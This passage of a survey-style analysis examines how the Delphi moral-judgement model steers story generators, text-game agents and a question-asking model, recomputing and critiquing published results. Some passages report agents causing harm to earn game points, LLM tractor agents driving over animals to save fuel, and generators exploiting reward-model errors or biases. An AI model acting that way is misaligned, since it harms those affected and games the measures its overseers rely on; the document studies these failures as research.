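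Delphi's lead over the best other method is statistically significant only on care and impact. Its leads over beam search on fairness, and over the sentiment classifier on loyalty and sanctity, could be due to chance. The lowest gain in the published range, 12.1%, is the one on sanctity and is therefore uncertain, but the main text of the 2025 article gives the range without that qualification. The scores for the four foundations all correspond to whole numbers out of 300 ratings. If they are simple counts, Delphi's lead on sanctity is 131 to 117.

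### Morality or pleasantness

Stories about good people also tend to be pleasant, so a method that rewarded only pleasantness would raise some of these scores too. Jiang and colleagues included the sentiment classifier for this reason.

The published examples are mixed. In the clearest success, Javier notices some children playing handball near his house. Delphi's choices produce a kind story with a happy ending, in which he asks his parents whether he can join in, plays for hours and makes them proud. The sentiment classifier's choices also produce a happy ending, but an unkind one, in which he is always the best player and is happy to have made the other children jealous.

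In another story, Craig "used to always go play darts". Delphi's version and the one from beam search both have him enter a tournament. With Delphi he wins it and now practises every day, whereas with beam search he loses all his matches and gives up darts. Losing at darts is not immoral, and giving up fits "used to" better, so Delphi seems to have rewarded a happy ending here.

The third story begins with the fact that Sandy is Louie's mother. In the beam search continuation, the two are married for many years and then divorced, and Jiang and colleagues cite the marriage as the kind of content Delphi helps to avoid. But Delphi's version stops making sense halfway through. Sandy is a sweet woman who loves her son, and then Louie is suddenly sad that she is gone and misses "her being his mom". The version chosen by the sentiment classifier, in which Sandy gives him a chocolate bar at the grocery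 store, is much more coherent. Delphi's score does not measure whether one sentence follows from another, so affectionate sentences can be chosen even when they don't fit together. Delphi's version does end in grief, which is at least evidence that the score measures something other than cheerfulness.

Judging roughly from the average scores, perhaps half of Delphi's overall benefit comes from making the stories more pleasant. On care, beam search scores 28.0, the sentiment classifier 39.3 and Delphi 51.3, so the classifier, which selects only for tone, achieves about half of Delphi's improvement over beam search. It also achieves about half of the improvement on sanctity and impact, and two thirds on loyalty, but it does not help at all on fairness.

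That estimate could be too low. The sentiment classifier was far smaller than Delphi and was trained on sentences from film reviews, whereas Delphi's training data included situations from ROCStories itself. Delphi might just be better at recognising a pleasant turn of events in this kind of story. A fairer control would be an 11-billion-parameter model trained to rate the tone of everyday situations. The impact measure, where Delphi has its largest lead in points, is also close to a measure of whether the story has a happy ending.

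A better test would use stories where the right thing to do is unpleasant, such as confessing to a mistake and losing a job over it. If Delphi still chose the confession, it would be hard to attribute the result to pleasantness.

A model that judged conduct perfectly might still judge fiction poorly, because describing bullying isn't bullying, and a story about forgiveness needs someone to do something wrong first. Delphi has no separate label for text that describes a bad act without approving of it. This limitation might be acceptable in a host system that writes children's stories, but not in one that writes crime novels.

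### Other ways of steering stories

Choosing between candidates works only if at least one of them is acceptable. If GPT-2 generates five cruel sentences, the program keeps the least cruel. An alternative is to change the generator. Before Delphi existed, *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties based on a classifier that detects violations of social norms. The classifier matched human judgements 81–90% of the time, and the training reduced norm-violating text by 27–61%, depending on the dataset.

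Fine-tuning means each story takes less compute to generate, because the classifier isn't needed after training. But over thousands of updates, the generator may also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Picking the best of five sentences is much less likely to exploit mistakes such as Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs. I expect the risk would grow if a developer raised the number of candidates from five to five thousand.

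More recent work on stories evaluates more than conduct. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a model that compares two continuations and explains why one is better, instead of giving a single score. The paper also supplies the characters' profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next, and the continuation has to be consistent with all three. A check like this might well have caught Sandy's disappearance. *StoryAlign* (2026), which provides a benchmark and a reward model for stories, used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o to screen the human-written stories separately for violent or explicit content. A developer could combine Delphi with a model of story quality in a similar way, using Delphi only to reject candidates.

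### Moral rules in the prompt

A score can only select text that already exists. A host system could instead put moral knowledge into the generator's input as text, so that it influences what the generator writes. Canary does this with rules of thumb, but those come from a smaller, retrained model.

Bang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions*, took the rules directly from two of Delphi's source datasets, Social Chemistry and Moral Stories. They mention Delphi only as a contrast. Asked whether we should kill one person to save five from a trolley, it answers "No", and they object that a question like this has more than one defensible answer. (Fraser and colleagues got "It's ok" when they described pulling the switch, so a host that pasted Delphi's verdict into a prompt would also have to worry about the wording.)

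The AiSocrates system answers letters to the ethics column of the *New York Times*. It first collects possible principles: the ten most relevant from a set of 300,000 rules of thumb, others that language models generate for each letter, and some that the researchers wrote based on Western and Eastern ethical theories. It ranks these by relevance and keeps up to three. Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a language model with 178 billion parameters, then writes a passage based on each principle in turn. The prompt includes two solved examples and everything the model has written so far about the letter.

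Annotators compared the system's answers to 130 letters with those of the philosophers who write the column, without knowing which were which. They found more than one perspective in 62.3% of the system's answers and 66.9% of the philosophers', a difference that was not statistically significant. They found sound reasoning in 64.6% of the system's answers but judged only 43.1% coherent. Bang and colleagues observe that an answer often starts from its principle but then departs from it.

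The views in an answer with "more than one perspective" can also differ little. One letter came from someone whose housemate planned to quarantine in their shared flat after a trip to Spain during the pandemic. The system chose one rule about telling the housemate of the risk to others and another about not spending time with friends who have the flu. Both rules favour caution, so the two resulting passages offer little contrast. The comparison with the philosophers also doesn't show how much the rules helped, because that would require answers from the same model without them.

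### Agreement and judgement examples compared

In *MOKA*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) come closest to comparing Delphi's two outputs as sources of knowledge. They built a system that finds morally significant events in news articles and identifies who acted, who was affected and which moral values were involved. Recognising moral words is often not enough to do this. For example, "invalidated" usually sounds negative, but when a court invalidates a law against same-sex marriage, the event is an example of fairness and care towards same-sex couples.

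The system is based on Flan-T5-large, a language model with about 770 million parameters. For each passage, it searches a bank of labelled moral scenarios for the three most similar ones and adds them, with their labels, to the model's input. Zhang and colleagues made seven banks and tested them separately. "Delphi (moral agreement)" has 200,000 statements labelled "morally agree" or "morally disagree". "Delphi (moral judgement)" has 400,000 actions, such as "enjoying your life with your family", labelled "morally good", "morally wrong" or "amoral" (their name for "discretionary").

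Despite their names, these labels come from Delphi's training data, not from the model. The comparison is therefore between two parts of the Norm Bank. None of the studies discussed here compares the answers Delphi generates.

The table gives the score with agreement examples first, then the score with judgement examples. The first two columns are for predicting which moral foundation an event involves, in the researchers' own news dataset and in the older eMFD dataset. The third column is for finding the word that marks the event, and the fourth is for choosing among ten moral values, such as care, harm and betrayal.

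| Set-up | Foundation, own dataset | Foundation, eMFD | Event word | Moral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios only | 62.5 / 63.7 | 30.0 / 30.4 | 46.6 / 47.0 | 55.9 / 57.5 |
| Scenarios, with some labels hidden in training | 63.2 / 62.3 | 30.3 / 30.1 | 47.6 / 47.4 | 56.3 / 55.6 |
| The same, plus a lexicon of moral words | 64.4 / 63.3 | 34.0 / 32.9 | 46.5 / 47.4 | 56.9 / 56.8 |
| The same, without training to group words by moral value | 63.3 / 63.9 | 33.2 / 32.1 | 47.3 / 46.7 | 57.2 / 57.2 |
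| Flan-T5-large with no added moral knowledge | 62.0 | 25.4 | 46.2 | 53.8 |

Both banks nearly always improve on the plain model, but neither is clearly better than the other. Agreement examples score higher in nine of the sixteen comparisons and judgement examples in six, with one tie, and the average difference is less than 0.1 points. Judgement examples score higher in every comparison in the first row and lower in every one in the second, so a detail of the training procedure matters more than the choice of bank. Agreement examples are also consistently better, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, for identifying who acted and who was affected. The reason isn't obvious, since the labels don't contain information about either.

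The judgement bank is twice the size of the agreement bank and covers different situations, so even a large difference would have been hard to interpret. A cleaner test would store each rule of thumb twice, once as a statement to accept or reject and once as an action to judge.

The content of the labels seems to matter more. A bank of 122,906 actions from Social Chemistry, labelled with moral foundations, scored up to 65.3 on the researchers' own dataset, against 64.4 for the better Delphi bank. The system has to predict those same moral foundations, and "good" or "agree" is only indirect evidence of them.

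Running Delphi itself could change the result. Delphi matches the annotators less often on judgement examples than on agreement examples, so the judgement labels would contain more errors. But it could judge the reported event directly, so the host would no longer depend on finding a similar scenario in the bank. The developer would lose the ability to read and check the examples behind a label, because Delphi doesn't indicate which examples its verdicts rest on.

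## Restraining an agent in text games

An agent's bad action changes the situation it has to act in next, unlike a story generator's bad sentence, which only spoils the story. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in text adventure games in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*. Their agent, GALAD (Game-value Alignment through Action Distillation), uses Delphi as a moral prior. Three of the five researchers had also worked on Delphi.

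GALAD learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and adjusts its weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Anything the reward leaves out does not affect what the program learns.

### The Jiminy Cricket games

The games come from Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark that Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) introduced in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*. It consists of 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, types a short command such as "go west", and reads what happens. The game awards points for solving puzzles and making progress.

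Students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code to mark every morally significant event. Each annotation records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Trespassing is a 1, theft a 2 and murder a 3. The annotations are meant for testing agents, not training them.

The points often conflict with the annotations. In *Border Zone*, a player who is being chased can topple a street vendor's cart and send dozens of people sprawling. The game neither rewards nor punishes this. Another game awards points for killing a lizard. In walkthroughs written by experts, the annotations label 17.2% of the actions that earn points as immoral.

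An agent trained only on points does harm partly because harmful actions sometimes earn points, but mostly because they carry no penalty. An untrained agent that chose among plausible commands at random had an average immorality score of 2.75 per episode. CALM, an agent trained to maximise points, scored 3.13, so most of the harm seems to come from trying things out.

To reduce it, Hendrycks and colleagues added a classifier trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS, and called the result CMPS. Whenever the classifier rates a command as immoral, the program subtracts 10 from the command's estimated value, which in effect bans it. The immorality score fell from 3.13 to 1.90, with almost no loss of progress. The researchers describe this as a 64% reduction, but it is 39%. (CALM's score is about 65% higher than CMPS's, which may be where the other figure came from.)

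The classifier receives only the command, which can leave out what makes an action wrong. In *Ballyhoo*, for example, "get glasses" is annotated as an attempted theft because the glasses belong to a blind guard. GALAD gives Delphi both the command and some of the surrounding text.

### How GALAD uses Delphi

A game of average difficulty allows around 10¹⁴ possible commands at each step, so the agent needs a generator to propose a few sensible ones. Delphi influences what this generator learns to propose:

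1. The researchers collect about 687,000 examples, each pairing a command with the one or two passages of game text before it. Some come from people playing and others from programs that play perfectly. None come from the Jiminy Cricket games.
2. Delphi judges each command together with its passage. GALAD uses only the probabilities of the three class labels, not the open-text answer.
3. The researchers train a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to produce the command from the passage. Examples that Delphi considers bad count for less.
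4. During play, GPT-2 proposes 40 commands based on the last two passages. A second network estimates how many points each will eventually lead to, and the program picks one at random, favouring those with higher estimates. Only this second network learns from the game's rewards.

The weight of an example in step 3 is

weight = λ × (1 − probability of "bad")

where λ is the same constant for every example. Only the probability of "bad" matters, so good and discretionary actions count equally. This suits the games better than the good-minus-bad score used for stories, because much of the play consists of opening doors and picking up lamps.

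Delphi does all its scoring before the agent plays any games, because scoring during training would take too much computation. With 40 commands to score at each of 15,000 training steps, one copy of one game from one starting point would require 600,000 scores. As a result, Delphi never judges a turn in any of the games used for the test, and the generator has to apply what it learned from Delphi's judgements of other games.

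### One invented turn

Suppose a training passage reads: "You are in a farmhouse kitchen. An old woman is asleep by the stove. There is a silver spoon on the table." Also suppose players have reached situations like this 100 times. The numbers in the table are invented, and λ is left out because it doesn't affect the shares.

| Command | Times typed | Probability of "bad" | Weighted count | Share after weighting |
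|---|---|---|---|---|
| take spoon | 50 | 0.90 | 5 | 10% |
| examine spoon | 20 | 0.05 | 19 | 38% |
| go north | 20 | 0.05 | 19 | 38% |
| wake woman | 10 | 0.30 | 7 | 14% |

A generator that learned these shares perfectly would propose taking the spoon 10% of the time instead of 50%. Suppose the agent then reaches a similar kitchen in a test game, where the spoon is worth points. If each of the 40 proposals is an independent draw, the chance that none of them is "take spoon" is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so the theft would almost certainly be on the list.

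Once an action is on the list, it carries no penalty. If the second network's estimates are 3 for taking the spoon, 1 for going north, 0.5 for examining the spoon and 0 for waking the woman, the agent takes the spoon 79% of the time. If taking the spoon is not on the list, the agent most often goes north.

The real generator is somewhat stricter because it discards the least likely words as it writes a command, so a sufficiently rare command never appears. Still, GALAD restrains the agent only by keeping actions off the list. A developer who raised the number of proposals to help the agent solve puzzles would also increase the number of harmful ones.

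### Less harm, but less than 25%

Ammanabrolu and colleagues ran each agent from five starting points in each game, with five repetitions. Completion is the percentage of available points that the agent earned. The harm score counts annotated harms to the agent and to others, regardless of severity. CMPS+ is CMPS with a generator trained on the same examples as GALAD's, but without Delphi's weights. NAIL is an older agent that follows hand-written rules.

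| Agent | Completion | Harm | Harm per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIL | 0.89% | 2.74 | 3.08 |
| CALM | 3.48% | 2.35 | 0.68 |
| CMPS | 3.39% | 1.48 | 0.44 |
| CMPS+ | 3.62% | 2.16 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 3.76% | 1.26 | 0.33 |

GALAD has the best average on every measure. According to the abstract, it improves task performance by 4% and reduces the frequency of harmful behaviour by 25%. The 4% is a relative gain, as completion rose from 3.62% to 3.76%, or 0.14 percentage points. The 25% is the fall in harm per unit of completion, from 0.44 to 0.33. Harm itself fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26.

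The two figures also use different baselines, though a summary could fairly have used either baseline for both. Compared with CMPS, GALAD did 15% less harm and completed 11% more. Compared with CMPS+, it did 42% less harm and completed 4% more.

The results vary a lot between games. GALAD did less harm than CMPS in 12 games, more in 12, and the same in one. Almost all of its lead in average harm comes from *Suspended*, *Deadline* and *Zork I*. GALAD also leads CMPS+ in average completion, but would be slightly behind without *Moonmist* and *Starcross*. A developer could not be confident that GALAD would do less harm than CMPS in a new game.

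These agents all stay under 4% completion and spend most of their time wandering near their starting points. Expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have a severity-weighted harm score of 0.14 per 1% completed, compared with 0.44 for GALAD. The experts do harm mainly when a puzzle requires it, so much of GALAD's remaining harm is probably unnecessary.

### How much of this is due to Delphi

The researchers also tested four variants of GALAD. Two of them add a smaller version of Delphi, based on T5-large, during the agent's training.

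| Variant | Completion | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| GALAD | 3.76% | 1.26 |
| Weights reversed to favour "bad" commands | 3.49% | 2.20 |
| Small Delphi lowers the value of bad commands | 3.54% | 1.33 |
| Small Delphi lowers the reward for bad commands | 2.45% | 1.53 |
| The benchmark's own annotations lower the value of bad commands | 3.52% | 0.45 |

Adding Delphi a second time made the agent worse on both measures. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that it is easier to teach an agent in advance what not to do than to have it balance points against penalties while it learns. That seems plausible, although the small Delphi's judgements may simply have been worse. The last row shows that, with accurate judgements, an agent can do much less harm and still make almost the same progress.

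The reversed agent's result is harder to explain. A generator trained towards commands that Delphi labels bad should do far more harm than one trained without Delphi, yet its score of 2.20 is close to CMPS+'s 2.16 and below CALM's 2.35. Perhaps ordinary players' transcripts already contain about as much harm as a generator can learn, or perhaps Delphi's labels match the annotations only loosely. The researchers also write that this agent did worse than CMPS on every measure, but its completion rate was slightly higher (3.49% against 3.39%).

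GALAD differs from CMPS in three ways: its moral model is much larger, that model reads some context, and GALAD applies it before play instead of during play. Weighting the same training examples with the ETHICS classifier could isolate Delphi's contribution. If the resulting agent did nearly as well as GALAD, the method would deserve most of the credit, not Delphi.

It would also help to know how well Delphi judges game text, but Ammanabrolu and colleagues publish no figure for this. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave their own classifier one immoral command and one other command, it rated the immoral one as worse 72.5% of the time.

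### Harm that depends on earlier events

Delphi did poorly on Jin and colleagues' scenarios, which were longer than most of its training examples. Game passages are often even longer and describe a lot of irrelevant scenery. If Delphi rated most long passages as bad, all the weights would shrink together and the generator would learn little about which commands to avoid.

The passages can also leave out the important fact, because Delphi reads at most two of them, and only one for about two thirds of the training examples. In the invented kitchen, the player may have learned ten turns earlier that the old woman wanted to give the spoon away, or that it was the last thing her husband left her.

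Ammanabrolu and colleagues publish three randomly chosen episodes in which GALAD did harm, and none of them ends with a command that looks harmful. In *Ballyhoo*, the agent asks the blind guard the same question twice. He first shows his scars from a lion attack, then says he would rather not talk about it any further. In *Planetfall*, the agent wanders down a corridor after an explosion on its spaceship, then types "abort", a word the game doesn't recognise. This is annotated as the most serious kind of harm to oneself. The third episode ends with "talk to orkan". Three episodes are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that the remaining harm is the kind a model would miss if it judged each command on its own.

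The benchmark also can't reward good judgement about context. Its annotations record whether an action is bad in some respect, even if something else outweighs it, so breaking a window counts as harm even when it is necessary. An agent that correctly made an exception would get a worse score.

To check the annotations, Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 of the annotated events, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers agreed with the good-or-bad label 67% of the time, but with the complete label, which included who was affected and how seriously, only 24% of the time. The researchers therefore left severity out of the harm score. The low agreement also means that small differences between agents may be weak evidence of which one people would prefer.

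Harm can also come later. Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, point out that an agent penalised only for its immediate action may avoid a small wrong now and end up where all the remaining options are worse. Their agent has a separate network that estimates future harm as well:

harm estimate = harm now + γ × estimated harm from the next step on

Here γ sets how much the future counts. A penalty rises automatically whenever the estimate exceeds a set limit. The network learns from the benchmark's annotations, which a real environment wouldn't provide, but one could in principle train it on Delphi's scores instead.

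### Later agents

Several later projects kept the Jiminy Cricket games but changed how the agent learns about morality. In *Stay Moral and Explore* (2023), Shi, Fang and colleagues have the agent switch between learning the task and learning to behave morally, and report better task performance with less immoral behaviour in various games. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues have the agent learn personal values from a small amount of human feedback. In *Patronus*, Sagar argues that GALAD's single scale from good to bad can't show why an action is wrong, and replaces it with separate scores for the five moral foundations.

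Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried the opposite of GALAD's timing. They took agents already trained to maximise points and added moral classifiers only when the agents played. They used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with annotated choices. The agent's choice combines two sets of probabilities:

final probability = (1 − α) × trained agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

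The classifier has no influence when α is 0 and full control when α is 1. The table gives points as a percentage of the maximum and scales violations so that a random agent scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| The same, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| The same, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Moral penalties during training | 27.7 | 106 |

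Mujtaba and colleagues consider their method better than moral penalties during training, because it causes fewer violations and needs no retraining. But the agent with α at 0.5 lost almost half its points, while the one penalised during training lost only about 7% and had nearly as few violations. The classifiers do better on the specific wrong they target. With α at 1, the agent steered away from killing had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for the agent penalised during training. However, agents at that setting earn no more points on average than a random one. These results support GALAD's approach of restraining an agent before it has learned to earn points by causing harm.

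Agents built on recent language models already have a good deal of moral knowledge, so the difficulty is getting them to act on it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed such agents in repeated games where moral behaviour lowers their payoff, and they often failed to behave morally even when the moral context was explicit. In *HarvestBench* (2026), agents make deliveries by tractor and can save fuel by driving over animals. Telling them that they would also be evaluated as moral agents greatly reduced the killing in every model tested, but only when the models could reason before acting. Without that instruction, one model described a pig as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free", but with it, the same model at the same spot used two extra units of fuel to avoid the pig.

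## Rewarding questions that would change the verdict

A short description often leaves out the fact that decides whether an action is wrong. Lying to a friend is usually wrong, but it may be right if the lie protects the friend's life. Delphi has no label for "it depends", so it gives a verdict on "lying to a friend" anyway, and that verdict may not fit the case the user has in mind. A person asked for advice would probably ask why the user lied before judging.

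Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to ask questions like this. Their system, ClarifyDelphi, looks for questions whose possible answers would lead to different moral judgements. Four of the seven researchers had also worked on Delphi.

A conclusion is defeasible if new information can overturn it. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) gives an everyday example: people performing on a stage presumably have an audience, but this is less likely if they are at a rehearsal. A weakener is a fact that undermines a judgement, and a strengthener is one that supports it. A weakener for the judgement "it's wrong" therefore makes the action look better.

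### From a question to a reward

ClarifyDelphi learns by reinforcement learning, like the agents in the text games, but its reward comes from Delphi instead of from a game:

1. A question writer reads the situation and generates a question about it.
2. Delphi judges the situation as it stands. A second model then writes two answers to the question, one to strengthen that judgement and one to weaken it.
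3. A third model merges each answer with the situation, which gives two fuller descriptions.
4. Delphi gives each description a probability of being good, discretionary or bad.
5. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the question writer's reward.

For example, the situation might be "learning how to take a joke" and the question "What was the joke?" When prompted for two opposing answers, GPT-3 produced a light-hearted joke among friends and an offensive joke. Delphi should judge these differently, so the question should earn a high reward.

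A separate classifier removes answers that contradict the situation or only repeat it. Training also penalizes the question-writing model for moving too far from its original version, which makes it less likely to produce odd text that happens to score well.

All the models, including the copy of Delphi, are based on T5-large. Training took 6,000 steps of 64 questions each, so this small Delphi judged about 768,000 completed descriptions. GALAD's researchers had avoided using Delphi on this scale during training, but here it took only about two days on four graphics processors.

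### Measuring how far the verdict moves

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two. If p and q are the probabilities that Delphi gives a label after the two answers, and m = (p + q) / 2, then

distance = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

where Σ adds up the terms for good, discretionary and bad. The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no label in common.

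The questions in this table about taking a car come from the researchers' instructions to their annotators. The lending example and all the probabilities are invented.

| Situation | Question | Answer | Good | Discretionary | Bad | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I took my neighbour's car | Did you ask beforehand? | Yes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| | | No | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | |
| I took my neighbour's car | What colour is the car? | Red | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.004 |
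| | | Blue | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | |
| I lent my neighbour my car | What was it for? | A hospital visit | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| | | A trip to the shops | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | |

For the question about asking beforehand, the averages are 0.16, 0.34 and 0.50. The sum is 0.532 for "yes" and 0.536 for "no", and the mean of the two sums is 0.53. The question about colour receives almost no reward.

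The lending example shows a weakness of the formula, which treats the three labels as unrelated categories, so a move from good to discretionary counts as much as a move from good to bad. Nobody did anything wrong in either version of the loan, yet the lending question earns a higher reward than the one about permission. Delphi often confuses good with discretionary, so some of that reward probably comes from a distinction it draws badly. A developer who only cared about wrongdoing could merge the two labels before computing the distance, which would reduce the lending question's reward to zero.

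### Learning to ask

The question writer learned from questions written by people before it was trained with rewards. For each of 6,425 situations, five crowdworkers each wrote a question, about 32,000 in total. They imagined a friend or colleague asking them for advice and wrote a question whose answer might change their mind. The instructions ruled out leading questions. For "sleeping with someone's partner", "Is that a moral thing to do?" was a bad question, and a good one was whether the partner was in an open relationship.

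Pyatkin and colleagues found that about 5,000 of these situations were enough and that adding the rest hardly helped. A version trained on questions from a reading-comprehension dataset did worst, because readers in that dataset ask about things the text already contains. The answer model learned from about 77,000 examples derived from an existing set of strengtheners and weakeners, plus 4,000 produced by GPT-3. The answer model hardly ever gave the same answer twice to one question.

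In use, ClarifyDelphi needs only the situation, and the user answers its questions. One published exchange starts with "stealing money from your parents". The system asks how, the user answers that the money came from their wallet, and the system then asks how much it was. The researchers stop after three rounds because the merged descriptions get worse and the questions become repetitive.

Some of the published questions are good, such as "What are they hiding?" when someone is angry with a partner for hiding things. Others miss the point. For "smoking in one's own home", the question is "What are the risks?", but it would be more useful to know who else lives there. For "paying more when you are able to because you make more", the system generates "What are you making?", apparently misinterpreting "make", which refers to income.

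### What people thought of the questions

Crowdworkers rated 500 questions from each system. Nearly all were grammatical, and at least 448 from each system were relevant and informative enough for the main test. There, the raters judged the situation, read the question, and considered whether any answer could change their mind and whether any could make them more certain. The last two columns of the table show how much the answers changed Delphi's own judgement and how often they changed its class label.

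| Source of the question | Could change the rater's mind | Could make the rater surer | Both | Average distance | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 47% | 73% | 44% | 0.191 | 25% |
| Always a "why" question | 41% | 60% | 37% | 0.159 | 22% |
| Candidate with the greatest distance, answers filtered | 37% | 64% | 35% | 0.259 | 33% |
| Question writer before any rewards | 37% | 54% | 34% | 0.144 | 21% |
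| Candidate chosen by a trained classifier | 36% | 55% | 33% | 0.138 | 21% |
| Candidate with the greatest distance, answers unfiltered | 34% | 53% | 30% | n/a | n/a |

ClarifyDelphi scores best on all three human measures. The reward raised the share of questions that could move a rater in both directions from 34% to 44%. ClarifyDelphi's lead over always asking "why" is seven percentage points. With about 500 questions per system, the standard error of that difference is around three points, so the lead is probably real but not large. Asking people for their reasons is evidently a good strategy, and it doesn't require training or Delphi.

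Even with ClarifyDelphi's questions, in 53% of cases raters could not think of an answer that would change their mind. There may be no such answer for some situations. The instructions for question writers gave "trying to poison your child" as an example.

### Which of Delphi's errors matter here

The story generator and GALAD both depend on Delphi labelling good and bad correctly, but ClarifyDelphi's reward depends only on how much Delphi's verdict differs between the two completed descriptions. If Delphi had learned "good" and "bad" the wrong way round, the verdicts in each pair would still be the same distance apart, so the reward would not change. The reward would also stay the same if the answer model swapped the strengthener and the weakener, because the formula treats both answers alike.

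This makes the method fairly robust to a bias that affects both answers equally. Suppose Delphi is too harsh about cars and doubles the odds of "bad" in both versions of the borrowing example. The probability of "bad" rises from 0.10 to 0.18 if the owner gave permission, and from 0.90 to 0.95 if not. The distance falls only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.50.

The tolerance has a limit. If Delphi multiplies the odds of "bad" by 20 instead, the probabilities rise to 0.69 and 0.99, and the distance falls to 0.16. The question is as useful as before, but asking it earns little reward because such a strict Delphi rates the action as bad whatever the answer. Delphi was about this strict in the rule-breaking scenarios of Jin and colleagues. In one of them, most people would let a child cannonball into the camp pool to escape a bee. A model trained on Delphi's judgements might never learn to ask why the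 child jumped.

A bias that affects the two answers differently is more serious, because it increases the reward. Delphi made more mistakes about the rights of homeless people than about those of most other groups. If its judgement outputs have the same bias, "Where does he live?" would earn a reward whenever "on the street" lowered the verdict on an otherwise identical action. The system would then learn to ask about housing because Delphi's verdicts are biased against homeless people. But the same question can also be useful, since a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, and the distance alone cannot show whether a question is useful or is rewarded because of a bias.

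Irrelevant wording causes the same problem. Delphi rates drum practice as acceptable at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm, so a question about the exact time could earn a high reward. Fraser and colleagues suggest that Delphi may have rejected pushing the man in the footbridge version of the trolley problem because "push him" sounds more violent than "pull the switch". An answer containing a violent verb could therefore change the verdict without adding a relevant fact.

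Delphi also labels imprudent acts "bad". *A Word on Machine Ethics* gives the example of drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. A question about allergies would therefore earn a reward. That would be fine for an advice service but misleading in a study of which facts matter to people's moral judgements.

Overconfidence makes all these effects larger. Jin and colleagues also scored each model with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Delphi scored 2.92, worse than the 1.00 for random guessing. When a model is nearly certain of most verdicts, its probabilities will often either barely change or swing almost from one extreme to the other, so a trivial change of wording can earn as much reward as a decisive fact.

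Choosing the candidate question with the greatest distance moves Delphi's judgements furthest, with an average distance of 0.259 and a changed label for 33% of answers. Yet raters found those questions less useful than ClarifyDelphi's, and slightly less useful than always asking "why". Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Delphi's imperfectly calibrated probabilities and warn against relying too much on them.

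The other four systems with a published distance, however, rank in the same order by distance as by human rating, so the reward does seem to indicate which questions matter. A likely explanation for the exception is that the highest of several scores for a single situation is often a fluke. ClarifyDelphi learns from hundreds of thousands of questions, so a fluke in one situation has little influence on it, although this averaging would not remove a consistent prejudice.

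### Testing for stability as well as change

According to *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of defeasible reasoning, an ideal reasoner revises its beliefs when new evidence matters and keeps them when it does not. ClarifyDelphi's reward covers only revision. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between changes that should leave a verdict alone, such as rewording and shifts in point of view, and added appeals, which might reasonably change it. The effects of these appeals are still hard to interpret, because the models assigned more blame to narrators who criticised themselves.

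A developer could build a similar check into the reward:

corrected reward = distance between the two answers − distance between two wordings of the same answer

This would lower the reward wherever Delphi is sensitive to phrasing. It would not help with the question about housing, because a prejudice can remain however the text is worded. To address that question, the developer would need pairs of answers whose differences people had marked as morally irrelevant.

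In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023), Rao, Jiang and colleagues replaced Delphi's reactions with human ratings. Their model writes the missing context directly and gives a reason. For example, setting a fire becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "in a field of dry grass", because the fire is likely to burn out of control. Crowdworkers rated about 20,000 such contexts, and the researchers trained a critic on the ratings to filter further examples. The team, which also included Pyatkin, describes the contexts that ClarifyDelphi elicits as elementary.

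A critic can also be wrong. The table shows the share of contexts that passed the critic and the share that people considered valid.

| Model | Passed the critic | Valid according to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, the original source of examples | 53% | 56% |
| First model, trained without the critic's filter | 60% | 51% |
| First model, with the filter | 68% | 54% |
| After two more rounds | 79% | 62% |
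| Final model | 86% | 71% |

The filtered training clearly worked, raising validity from 54% to 71%. But the critic's estimate, which was close to the human figure for GPT-3, was about 15 points too high for the final model. Some of this excess appeared without any filtering, so selection explains only part of it. The remaining errors include trivial contexts, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship". A distance-based reward could also favour such irrelevant details. Human ratings reduced the problem without removing it.

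Replacing Delphi with a newer language model would not resolve this either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that added context made nearly all the models tested more willing to break a rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. For a choice between two options, a move from 30% to 40% is a distance of only 0.008. Two opposed answers should move a model's judgement further than that, but the reward would still depend on separating small differences from the effects of phrasing.

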